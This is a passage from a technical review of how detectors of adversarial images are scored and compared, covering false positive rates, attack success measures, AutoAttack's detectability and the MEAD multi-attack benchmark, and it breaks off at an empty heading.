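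Two detectors can be compared at different FPRs if one has both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) reported such a result for their detector, AmI, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. AmI caught 94% of adversarial images on average with an FPR of 9.91%, while feature squeezing caught 55% with an FPR of 23.32%. Researchers later questioned whether AmI achieves both figures at the same setting.

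### The re-examination of "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

AmI protects face-recognition networks. It identifies the neurons that respond to features people can name, such as eyes and noses, then makes a copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens the others. If the two networks classify an image as different people, AmI flags it. A smaller value of the parameter β strengthens the chosen neurons more.

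Ma and Ye (2025) repeated the tests with the published code in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They object that the original test set held only adversarial images and so could not reveal false positives. This is true of the attack sets, which had 100 images per attack. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them. But Tao and colleagues also tested AmI on separate clean images, and reported an FPR of 9.91% on their main dataset and 8.97% on 1,000 photographs from another collection.

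More seriously, Ma and Ye could not reproduce the detection rates at β = 60, the value Tao and colleagues give. AmI detected 19% of images in one version of an attack that adds a patch to the face, compared with 97% in the original paper, and 66% of FGSM images, compared with 91%. Ma and Ye matched the published rates only by choosing β separately for each attack, from 8 to 19. Someone deploying a detector cannot do this, because they do not know which attack will be used. Ma and Ye give no FPR on clean images for those values, so it is unclear whether any single setting yields both the published detection rates and the published FPR.

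Their results at β = 5 show that a high detection rate can come with many false positives. They generated 6,705 images with the CW attack, of which 1,320 fooled the classifier, and AmI flagged all 1,320. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Ma and Ye class these as false positives but stress the 100% detection rate. The 5,385 images were failed attacks, so the 92% is not an ordinary FPR, but it suggests that AmI was flagging almost everything. At β = 60, in a run with 4,264 images, AmI flagged only 10 of the 4,251 that the classifier labelled correctly.

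An earlier dispute over AmI was about whether to count images or attempts. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reported a detection rate of 0%, lower than AmI's FPR. Carlini made each adversarial image without accounting for the detector and, if AmI caught it, tried again with a new wrong label. The median number of attempts was 25. The detection rate was 0% per original image because every one eventually yielded an adversarial version that AmI missed. For an image at the median, however, AmI had stopped 24 of 25 attempts, or 96%. Counting per image is right if the attacker can test images privately on a copy of the detector. If every attempt goes to the real system, the failed ones may expose the attacker.

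Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini considered only false negatives, and report that AmI catches all of these attacks at β = 5. The later figures weaken this defence, since a detector that flags nearly everything is hard to evade.

### Attack success, bypass rate and the choice of denominator

Some papers score the attacker instead of the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, define the attack success rate at N% FPR, or SR@N, as

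SR@N = (attacks that produce the chosen wrong label and pass the detector) / (all attacks tried),

with the threshold set to flag N% of clean images. They report SR@5, because many earlier papers use a 5% FPR, and SR@50, which they consider an extreme upper bound. At 50% FPR, the system would reject half of all clean images.

An SR@5 of 94% can mean that 94 of 100 attacks fool the classifier and the detector flags none of them, or that all 100 fool the classifier and the detector flags 6. The detector stops no attacks in the first case and 6% of them in the second. Mixtures of the two are also possible, so SR@N needs to be reported with the classifier's own failure rate. SR@N also counts an attack as a failure if the image gets a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose, although the system has still made a mistake.

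The bypass rate in *Learning to Verify* leaves out attacks that did not fool the classifier:

bypass rate = (successful adversarial examples that pass the detector) / (all successful adversarial examples).

The bypass rate is 100% in the first case above and 94% in the second, so it distinguishes them. But it can be high even when the attack is weak. If only 20 of 1,000 attacks fool the classifier and 19 of those pass the detector, the bypass rate is 95% and the attack success rate is 1.9%. *Learning to Verify* avoids this ambiguity by also reporting how often its attacks fooled the classifier, which was at least 96.4% of the time.

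At a single threshold, the bypass rate equals 100% minus the detection rate on successful attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, the two rates do not add up to exactly 100% because the bypass rate uses a different threshold for each predicted class.

Detection rate can also be calculated per original image rather than per altered image. Granese and colleagues make several altered versions of each image and count the image as detected only if the detector flags every version that fools the classifier. If ten versions of each image fool the classifier and the detector catches nine of them, its detection rate is 90% by the usual count and 0% by theirs.

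### Robust accuracy with detection

The scores so far treat the detector separately from the classifier, or count only attacks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines an error measure for the two together. Its complement is robust accuracy with detection, the share of images x with correct label y for which

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

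Here f is the whole system, which either gives a label or rejects the image. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected every image would get a perfect score.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 7 of 100 clean images and the detector wrongly rejects another 5. The remaining 88 pass the first condition. If an attacker can alter 40 of those so that each gets a wrong label and passes the detector, robust accuracy is 48%. This figure is an upper limit, because the definition covers every change within the budget and a better attack might succeed on more images.

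A single AUROC is not enough to calculate a useful bound on this score, as detectors A and B above suggest. A useful bound can be calculated from the FPR and the rate of missed attacks at the same threshold, once the classifier's ordinary errors are added.

Tramèr's measure gives the same credit for rejecting an altered image as for labelling it correctly. This suits systems where wrong answers are the main danger, but an attacker who only wanted the system to reject legitimate images could succeed without lowering the score.

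### Test power for sets of images

Some detectors judge a batch of images together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this in *USAD* as a statistical test of whether a batch comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. The test measures the difference between the two sets and raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold.

A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the reference images and the batch, shuffles them into two new groups of the original sizes, and computes the difference again. After many shuffles, the threshold is the value that only a share α of the shuffled differences exceed. A clean batch then triggers an alarm with probability of about α. The main score is test power:

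power = (batches containing adversarial images that trigger an alarm) / (all batches containing adversarial images).

Power depends on the size of the batch. Zhou and colleagues examined a common test based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of the two sets. Its power was 91% with 100 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. These figures are not comparable to detection rates, because the test does not identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues add that a harmless change in the incoming images, such as a shift in their distribution, can also trigger the test.

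The false alarm rate applies to batches as well. If 10,000 clean images arrive in batches of 50, a test with α = 5% raises about 10 false alarms among the 200 batches, and each one makes 50 clean images suspect. Power also depends on the proportion of adversarial images in a batch, which Zhou and colleagues vary from 100% down to 20%. If attacks arrived at random in the earlier example, where 1% of images were adversarial, only about 40% of batches of 50 would contain an adversarial image. Power measured on batches with at least 20% adversarial images gives little indication of how the test would perform in that setting.

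## Comparisons on attacks that ignore the detector

Most published comparisons of detectors use detector-unaware attacks. Researchers make images that fool the classifier, then run the same images through several detectors. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran one of the broadest of these comparisons, testing eight detectors on four image datasets. Their results date from 2021, and newer detectors have appeared since, but the review still shows how the choice of attack, false positive rate and training data can decide which detector looks best.

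### The design of the eight-detector comparison

Three of the eight detectors are supervised: KD+BU, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and NSS, which looks for pixel statistics that are unusual in natural photographs. The unsupervised ones are feature squeezing, MagNet, DNR, NIC and SFAD. DNR fits extra classifiers to several internal layers and rejects an image if their combined score is low for every class. NIC learns each layer's normal activations and how they normally relate to the next layer's. SFAD combines internal features with estimates of the classifier's uncertainty. Members of the review team had helped develop two of the detectors they were comparing, NSS and SFAD.

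Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one classifier for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some of their attacks use the classifier's gradients, and others (Square Attack, HopSkipJump, and rotation and shift) use only its outputs. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
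|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.73 | 89.11 | 94.98 | 64.48 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 (32 on MNIST) | 76.97 | 14.45 | 15.06 | 12.14 |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8 (32 on MNIST) | 19.05 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| CW, L∞ | 38.98 | 20.95 | 23.73 | 16.64 |
| DeepFool | 4.96 | 4.80 | 6.12 | 0.52 |
| Square Attack | 4.66 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation and shift | 22.04 | 52.57 | 17.00 | 52.28 |

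The attacks on MNIST needed larger perturbation budgets. Even under FGSM at ε = 32, the classifier labelled three quarters of the digits correctly. Rotation and shift lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by only about 12 percentage points, while HopSkipJump fooled every classifier on every image. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested adversarial images generated using substitute classifiers.

### Detection rates on CIFAR-10

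KD+BU caught 35% of FGSM images and 84% of BIM images at ε = 8, but only 0.08% of FGSM images at ε = 32. The last figure is surprising because a larger change should be easier to detect, and even random flagging at 5% FPR would catch about 5% of the images. Either KD+BU gave these images lower scores than clean ones, or the retrained detector flagged almost nothing. The second explanation is plausible, since the retrained detector's FPR fell to 0% for some attacks.

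Feature squeezing and KD+BU have almost opposite strengths on gradient attacks. The table shows their detection rates, in per cent, for five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Classifier still correct | Feature squeezing | KD+BU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 8 | 1.90 | 8.74 | 84.47 |
| BIM, ε = 16 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 99.55 |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8 | 0.78 | 8.20 | 92.27 |
| PGD, L1, ε = 10 | 10.56 | 70.70 | 9.67 |
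| HopSkipJump | 0 | 84.16 | 28.03 |

KD+BU would clearly win a benchmark with only the first three attacks, while one with only the last two would favour feature squeezing. The attacks' strength against the classifier does not explain the difference. HopSkipJump and BIM at ε = 16 both fooled the classifier on nearly every image, yet KD+BU caught 28% of one set and almost all of the other.

Rejecting every image that either detector flagged would catch at least 70% of the images from each of these attacks. It would also raise more false alarms, with an FPR of up to the sum of the two detectors' FPRs. This estimate depends on the KD+BU figures, which come from a separate version of the detector for each attack.

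Average detection rates hide such differences, and they depend on how many versions of an attack the test includes. MagNet caught every FGSM image at ε = 32 but very few at 8 and 16. Its average is 1.9% over the two smaller budgets, and including ε = 32 raises it to 34.6%.

### Averages at different false positive rates

On MNIST, NIC caught 99.84% of adversarial images on average, compared with 78.69% for MagNet, but it also flagged 10.12% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for MagNet. In the earlier example, with 100 adversarial images among 10,000, NIC would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 1,000 clean images, so 9% of its alarms would be real. MagNet would catch 79 and flag about 20 clean images, so 80% of its alarms would be real.

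These figures do not show which detector is better, because the two flag different shares of clean images. Letting MagNet flag 10.12% of them could only raise its detection rate, possibly to NIC's level or higher. Limiting NIC to 0.2% could lower its detection rate by an unknown amount.

*VoteAlign* reports a case where most of a detector's apparent success came from false alarms. It tested GeoLID, which combines local intrinsic dimensionality scores from several layers, at two thresholds on the same attacked images from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The first threshold, chosen on ordinary ImageNet photographs for an FPR of 0.5%, caught 84.16% of the attacks but also flagged 56.95% of the clean satellite images. The second, chosen on clean satellite images, flagged 0.2% of them and caught 28.71% of the attacks.

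Some recent papers set the same target FPR for every detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) chooses each threshold on a separate set of clean images so that about 2% of them score above it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the satellite example shows that the measured FPR can be far from the target if the clean test images come from another source.

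### Detectors trained on the attack they face

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained KD+BU and LID separately for each attack, using 70% of the test data, and then tested them on the same attack. Each KD+BU result therefore comes from a different detector, with its own weights for density and uncertainty. A defender would need to know the attack and its budget in advance to choose the right one. The five unsupervised detectors had no attack-specific training, so the comparison favours KD+BU and LID.

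High scores are hard to interpret when a detector is trained and tested on the same attack. KD+BU caught 84% of BIM images after training on BIM images from the same classifier at the same budget, but it might catch far fewer from an attack it had not seen. Low scores are more informative, because unfamiliarity with the attack can't explain them. KD+BU caught only 9.67% of the L1 images from PGD even after training on that attack, so its two measurements, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty, probably contained little usable information about those images.

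Detectors are still commonly trained on the same attack they are tested on, although recent papers usually report this as a separate setting. In its standard setting, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* trains a new detector for each of five attacks, using 70% of the images for training and 15% each for validation and testing. In a second setting, it trains on PGD alone and tests on the other four attacks. *FeatureLens* also tests both ways, and leaves same-attack results out of its table on unseen attacks because they would overstate how well the detector generalises. Two older detectors in the *FeatureLens* comparison did much worse on DAmageNet than on gradient attacks, even when trained on DAmageNet.

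A detector trained on a mixture of attacks can be used without identifying the attack in advance, but its training data still included all of them. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial images from a graph of the classifier's internal activity, uses such a mixture and avoids calling the result "attack-agnostic". It also trains on gradient-based attacks and tests on gradient-free ones, then does the reverse. Its same-attack tests on CIFAR-10 have only 200 clean images per attack, so an FPR of 1% would be two false alarms.

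Testing a detector on an attack it was not trained on may still be undemanding if the two attacks are similar. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trains a detector on one attack at a time and tests it on eight, seven of which are FGSM or closely related gradient attacks. After training on FGSM, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on the other gradient attacks. Its F1 score was 84.39% on the eighth attack, TIPIM, which was designed to disguise faces. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, averaged here over the clean and adversarial classes.

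### Why AutoAttack images can be easy to detect

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under attack. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found that AutoAttack leaves no obvious clues in an image's pixels but leaves systematic traces in its frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues used these traces in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) to argue that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at its usual budget of 8/255. They thought an attack that changes images this much would rarely succeed in practice because even a simple detector would stop it.

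Lorenz and colleagues' detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly each frequency is present in the image. It passes these strengths to a logistic regression or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The version they call black-box uses only the image, while the one they call white-box also uses the classifier's internal feature maps. Here the labels refer to what the detector can inspect, and the attacker is unaware of the detector in both cases.

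They measure an attack by its success rate under defence (ASRD):

ASRD = ASR × FNR,

where ASR is the share of images on which the attack fools the classifier and FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. An attack that fools the classifier on 90% of images and evades the detector 20% of the time has an ASRD of 18%. The measure resembles Bryniarski and colleagues' SR@N, but without a fixed FPR.

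Lorenz and colleagues compared AutoAttack with five other attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and several reduced versions of ImageNet and a collection of celebrity faces. They used 1,500 images per attack and a supervised detector for each. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the random forest that sees only the image, in per cent. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 and not FPR, but with equal numbers of clean and adversarial test images, which their figures fit, the FPR follows from

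FPR = 2d/F1 − d − 1,

where d is the detection rate, or 1 − FNR.

| Attack | ASR | Missed by detector (FNR) | ASRD | F1 | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08 | 0 | 0 | 97.72 | 4.7 |
| BIM | 99.37 | 0 | 0 | 95.54 | 9.3 |
| PGD | 99.27 | 0 | 0 | 95.24 | 10.0 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 0 | 0 | 96.31 | 7.7 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 | 53.33 | 49.47 | 42.0 |
| CW | 100 | 42.67 | 42.67 | 53.75 | 56.0 |

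AutoAttack, DeepFool and CW all fooled the classifier on every image, so they would score equally on a benchmark of the unprotected classifier. The detector caught every AutoAttack image but could not tell DeepFool and CW images from clean ones. For example, it flagged 57% of CW images and 56% of clean images. FGSM, BIM and PGD were as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the detector seems to catch fixed-budget attacks in general.

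ASRD can mislead because it ignores false alarms. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the same type of detector held AutoAttack to an ASRD of 11%, but the implied false positive rate was 34%. On the 128 by 128 version, a logistic regression missed no DeepFool images, but its F1 of 66.67% is what a detector gets by flagging every image in a balanced test. The formula would give DeepFool an ASRD of 0%, but Lorenz and colleagues mark that value as missing.

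### AutoAttack with smaller budgets

An attacker could make AutoAttack harder to detect by lowering its perturbation budget, but the attack may then fool the classifier less often. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, the random forest missed 26.33% of the adversarial images, but the attack fooled the classifier on only 56.39% of images, so the ASRD was 14.85%. This is higher than the 0% at ε = 8/255 but still well below the ASRDs of CW and DeepFool.

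Reducing the budget weakens the attack much less on ImageNet. On 32-by-32-pixel images, AutoAttack still fooled the classifier 99.67% of the time at a budget of 1/255. The detector that uses only the image then did no better than chance, and the ASRD was 48.84%, compared with 48.33% for CW and 53.00% for DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that other attacks outperform AutoAttack even at its best budget, but in this case the difference nearly disappears. It remains large for the version of the detector that uses the feature maps, where the ASRD was 6.31% for AutoAttack and 51.33% for CW.

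No reply from the RobustBench team appears to have been published. *RobustBench* itself answers part of the criticism, since its stated aim is to measure the robustness of classifiers accurately at a reasonable computational cost. AutoAttack serves that aim by finding wrong answers within a budget, whether or not a detector would notice the change. *RobustBench* also invites other researchers to submit results from attacks adapted to particular defences.

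Lorenz and colleagues tested only classifiers with ordinary training, whereas most of the leading models on RobustBench were trained on adversarial examples. An attacker has to change an image more to fool an adversarially trained classifier. A budget of 8/255 may therefore be excessive against an ordinary classifier but reasonable against a robust one. CW and DeepFool might also be easier to detect when the classifier is robust, because they have to make larger changes.

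### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Aldahdooh and colleagues set up a website for their results and invited others to add detectors, attacks and classifiers. The site still shows only the review's results, with one classifier for each dataset, so newer comparisons appear mainly in papers that propose a new detector. The researchers proposing the detector choose the attacks and adapt the competing methods themselves.

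*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 13 kinds of altered images, including patches, rotations and blurring. The paper's own detector rounds pixel values to nearby prime numbers according to a secret key, then compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the classifier's features. On CIFAR-10, it classified at least 95% of images correctly for every attack except blurring, for which it classified 85.7% correctly.

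The accuracy of the older detectors again varied by attack. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 91.3% accurate on PGD but 68.9% on AutoAttack, while feature squeezing was 74.4% accurate on PGD and 82.7% on AutoAttack. On blurred images, both were close to the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test.

MagNet's results also depended on the classifier under attack. Against PGD, its F1 score was 0.78 with ResNet-18, a conventional image network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the score was 0.01, meaning MagNet caught almost none of the adversarial images. Aldahdooh and colleagues could not have found such a difference because they used only one classifier per dataset.

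Kaul and colleagues' main tables give accuracy and F1 instead of detection rates at a fixed FPR. If half of the test images were adversarial, MagNet's accuracy and F1 on ResNet-18 imply that it caught about 67% of PGD images at an FPR of about 5%, but under 1% of Square Attack images at an FPR of about 12%. One threshold applied to the same clean images should give the same FPR for every attack, so either the threshold or the mix of images must have differed between the two tests. Reporting a single FPR for each detector would have avoided this ambiguity.

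*VoteAlign* sets one threshold per detector and keeps it for all five attacks. It chooses each threshold using 50,000 clean images, with a target FPR of 0.1% and a margin that keeps the chance of exceeding this target to 5%. It then measures the actual FPR on another 100,000 clean images. The protected classifier is a version of CLIP that labels ImageNet photographs. *VoteAlign* tests all detectors on the same successful attacks, with a budget of 3/255. The table shows six of the eight detectors and four of the attacks, leaving out two simple detectors built for the comparison and a longer run of PGD. All figures are percentages.

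| Detector | Measured FPR | PGD | APGD, usual loss | APGD, alternative loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053 | 13.80 | 0.10 | 53.91 | 0.26 |
| GeoLID | 0.096 | 22.31 | 27.07 | 12.59 | 26.65 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.079 | 21.46 | 35.75 | 34.77 | 36.56 |
| CSR | 0.099 | 76.55 | 98.79 | 18.55 | 98.99 |
| TTP | 0.089 | 95.56 | 99.77 | 59.08 | 99.64 |
| VoteAlign | 0.027 | 99.97 | 100 | 99.48 | 100 |

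Detection rates still change sharply with the attack, although the FPRs are low and fairly similar. CSR, which measures how features change when it filters the image's frequencies, detected 98.79% of the images from one version of APGD and 18.55% from the other. TTP, which adds padding around the image, fell from 99.77% to 59.08%. Defend-CLIP, which compares features at several noise levels, had a higher detection rate on the second version than on the first.

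Each detector's result on AutoAttack is within one percentage point of its result on APGD with the usual loss, probably because APGD with that loss produced most of the AutoAttack images. A benchmark that used only AutoAttack would have shown CSR catching 99% of attacks, and would not have shown its weakness against the alternative loss.

VoteAlign, the paper's own detector, has the highest detection rates and the lowest FPR. It averages three scores computed from CLIP's internal features and flags an image only if both the average and a separate classifier indicate an attack. It had an advantage because it was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD images at the same budget of 3/255. GeoLID was trained on 256 pairs, and the other existing detectors in the table were trained on no PGD examples. VoteAlign's success against APGD shows that it generalizes beyond PGD images, but the two attacks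 are closely related.

*VoteAlign* tests five attacks, all with a fixed L∞ budget. It omits attacks that seek the smallest possible change, which Lorenz and colleagues' simple detector could not catch. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* tests both kinds and reports a similar difference. Its detector matched or beat older methods on FGSM and BIM images from CIFAR-10, but did worse than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector on CW and DeepFool images from CIFAR-100.

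## Tests on several attacks at once and on unfamiliar attacks

Separate scores for each attack do not show how often an attacker could get past a detector by trying several. If a detector catches 90% of the images from each of four attacks, it may miss the same 10% of images every time or a different 10% each time. In the second case, 40% of the images have at least one version that the detector misses. Granese and colleagues designed MEAD to measure this by counting detections per original image.

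### MEAD's counting rule

Granese and colleagues group their attacks by norm and budget. The group for an L1 budget of 40, for example, has four runs of PGD, each with a different loss function. The group for an L∞ budget of 0.125, with pixel values from 0 to 1, has 13 attacks: FGSM, BIM and PGD, each run once with each of the four losses, plus Square Attack.

The test discards any attacked version of an image that fails to fool the classifier. The image counts as a true positive if the detector flags all the remaining versions, and as a false negative if it misses any. A clean image counts as a false positive if the detector flags it, and as a true negative if it doesn't.

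Suppose three versions of an image fool the classifier and the detector gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the image under MEAD because it doesn't flag all three. The AUROC under MEAD is therefore the chance that, among the versions of a random image that fool the classifier, the lowest score is higher than the score of a random clean image.

This also changes the AUROC expected from guessing. A detector that gave every input an independent random score would have an AUROC of 50% on one attack, but 20% on four successful attacks and about 7% on 13. A detector that gave an image and all its altered versions the same score would still have an AUROC of 50%. An AUROC below 50% under MEAD is therefore not always worse than guessing.

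### The four loss functions

An attack such as PGD raises a loss step by step, and MEAD varies that loss. Let p be the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, q its probabilities for the altered one, and y the correct label. The four losses are

cross-entropy: −log q_y,

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ),

Fisher-Rao distance: 2 arccos(Σ √(pₖqₖ)),

Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σ qₖ²),

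with each sum running over the classes k. Cross-entropy is the usual choice and depends only on the probability of the correct label. KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance measure how far the prediction has moved from the clean one. Gini impurity ignores both the clean prediction and the correct label, and is largest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "truck" and 10% of "frog". An attacker can turn the photograph into image A, with probabilities of 10% for truck and 90% for frog, or image B, with 49% for truck and 51% for frog. The classifier would mislabel both as "frog".

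| Loss | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence | 1.76 | 0.38 |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| Gini impurity | 0.09 | 0.29 |

An attack that maximises any of the first three losses would choose A, a confident mistake, while one that maximises Gini impurity would choose B, which is close to the decision boundary.

How often an attack fools the classifier also depends on its loss. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 40, PGD succeeded on 95% of images with cross-entropy, 70% with Gini impurity, 62% with KL divergence and 54% with Fisher-Rao distance. Granese and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained with cross-entropy. Another likely reason is that KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance are at their minimum of zero for the unaltered image, so KL divergence in particular gives an attack little direction near its starting point.

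### A two-class example

Granese and colleagues use 600 points on a plane to show that the choice of attack loss affects detection. Half the points come from a Gaussian centred at (1, 1) and half from one centred at (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1. They train a small network to separate the two classes, then attack it with PGD, choosing L∞ budgets that reduce its accuracy to 50%. The required budget is 1.2 when the loss is cross-entropy and 5 when it is Gini impurity. The cross-entropy attack pushes points into the other class's region, while the Gini attack gathers them where the network is least certain.

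The detector is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between clean and altered points. When trained on Gini points, it was 87% accurate on Gini points but 63% accurate on cross-entropy points. When trained on cross-entropy points, it was 71% accurate on cross-entropy points and 62% accurate on Gini points. A detector trained on both kinds was 79.8% accurate on Gini points and 66.3% accurate on cross-entropy points.

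The budgets are large compared with the clouds. The point (1, 1) is only 1 away from the midline in the L∞ norm, so a budget of 1.2 can move a typical point to where the other class is more common. A detector that uses only a point's position can hardly distinguish the moved point from a clean member of that class, which probably explains why accuracy is 71% even on familiar points. Adversarial changes to a photograph should leave its true class intact, so these percentages do not predict how much accuracy a detector of adversarial images would lose.

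### Results on CIFAR-10

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on a ResNet-18 classifier. They trained the three supervised detectors (KD+BU, LID and NSS) only once, on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 0.03125 (about 8/255), whereas Aldahdooh and colleagues had retrained KD+BU and LID for each attack. The table shows AUROC in per cent on L1 attacks, averaged over seven budgets from 5 to 40.

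| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Gini | Fisher-Rao | All four (MEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 92.9 | 75.4 |
| NSS | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| KD+BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 50.9 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 88.9 | 69.1 | 50.8 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 49.6 |

Feature squeezing falls from about 93% on three of the losses to 75.4% on all four, almost entirely because of the Gini attacks. This may be because the method simplifies the image and measures how far the classifier's probabilities move. If squeezing returned the probability of "truck" to 90% for both images in the earlier example, that probability would rise by 80 percentage points for image A but only 41 for image B.

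KD+BU and LID detect Gini attacks best, but their scores against all four losses at once are far below their scores on any single loss, so they must miss different images under different losses. LID's gap was largest at a budget of 40, where its AUROC was 83.8% on the hardest single loss and 54.9% on all four.

With an L2 budget of 2, KD+BU had an AUROC of 99.8% on cross-entropy attacks and could catch 95% of them without flagging any clean images. On the combined attacks, its AUROC was 81.3%, and catching 95% meant flagging 89.7% of clean images. Its lowest AUROC on combined attacks was 29.2%, at an L∞ budget of 0.03125. An average of 8.28 attacks per image succeeded in this group, and independent random scores would give an AUROC of only 11% against eight attacks. Granese and colleagues nevertheless describe KD+BU as worse than a random detector in most settings.

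Averaged over all norms, the AUROC under MEAD was 71.8% for NSS, 66.4% for feature squeezing, 64.6% for MagNet, 64.0% for LID and 53.0% for KD+BU. Even NSS would have to flag 66.1% of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones. On MNIST, MagNet had the highest AUROC, at 93.4%, and KD+BU again had the lowest, at 51.5%.

The CIFAR-10 ranking depends on how the groups are averaged. The averages give equal weight to L1, L2, L∞ and a fourth group, which contains only a rotation-and-shift attack. That attack fooled the classifier on only 24% of images, and the combined rule has no effect on a group with only one attack. Without this group, feature squeezing would average 67.7% and NSS 66.2%, which reverses their order.

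### Why a combined score can beat a single one

Feature squeezing scored higher on all four losses together (75.4%) than on Gini attacks alone (73.5%), even though the combined test also requires catching any successful Gini version. The combined score can be higher because the two tests cover different images. If the Gini attack fails on an image and the other three succeed, the image is left out of the Gini test but included in the combined one, where feature squeezing only has to catch versions that it detects easily.

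The size of this effect can be estimated for an L1 budget of 40. The Gini attack succeeded on 70% of images, and feature squeezing had an AUROC of 71.4% on them. The combined test includes at least the 95% of images on which the cross-entropy attack succeeded. If feature squeezing had an AUROC of about 99% on the additional images, as it did against the other losses, its combined score could be nearly 80%. The actual score was 74.6%.

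Granese and colleagues give this explanation themselves, but their formula for true positives does not match it. In the formula, an image is a true positive only if every attack fools the classifier and the detector flags every version. An image with one failed attack and three detected ones would be neither a true positive nor a false negative. Since the Fisher-Rao attack succeeded on only 54% of images at an L1 budget of 40, at most 54% could be true positives. In the accompanying text, they instead discard the failed versions and keep the image. Anyone repeating the test should state which rule they use.

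### More attacks, lower scores

Adding an attack can never raise the detector's result on an image already in the test. A detector that independently catches each version of an image 90% of the time would catch every version 66% of the time with four attacks and 28% with 12. MEAD's L1 groups have four attacks and its L∞ groups have 12 or 13, so lower L∞ scores do not show that individual L∞ attacks are harder to detect.

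One attack can also sharply lower a detector's score against a group. NSS had an AUROC of 83.0% against the 12 attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03125, but 9.4% at a budget of 0.125, where the group also includes Square Attack. The lower figure was the same whichever loss the other attacks used, so Square Attack almost certainly caused the drop.

The attacker in MEAD does not know the detector, which Granese and colleagues name as a limitation. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), Granese, Romanelli and colleagues argue that such attackers are nevertheless more realistic, because a mixture of standard attacks can do serious damage without inside information. But as with Carlini's repeated attempts on AmI, counting per image suits an attacker who can test images privately. An attacker who does not know the detector would have to send every version,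 and a detector that flagged 12 of 13 would have 12 chances to expose the attack.

### Combining specialised detectors

Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, respond to MEAD by combining four small detectors, each trained on PGD images from one of the four losses. Used alone, each detector can fail badly on attacks that use a different loss. The Gini-trained detector caught 0% of the images from a Fisher-Rao attack with an L1 budget of 40.

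For each image, the method takes a weighted average of the four detectors' probabilities that the image is adversarial. It chooses the weights to minimize the average's largest divergence from any one detector. If one detector gives a probability of 99% and the other three each give 1%, the result is 50%, while an ordinary average would be about 26%. A single confident detector therefore has more influence, including when it wrongly flags a clean image.

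On MEAD's L1 test at a budget of 40, the combination had an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 76.1% for NSS. Its largest lead over NSS was 79.5 percentage points, on the group of attacks that includes Square Attack at an L∞ budget of 0.125. This comparison favoured the combination because its member detectors were trained at that budget, while NSS was trained at 0.03125. At small L∞ budgets, the combination did slightly worse than NSS.

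### Degrees of unfamiliarity

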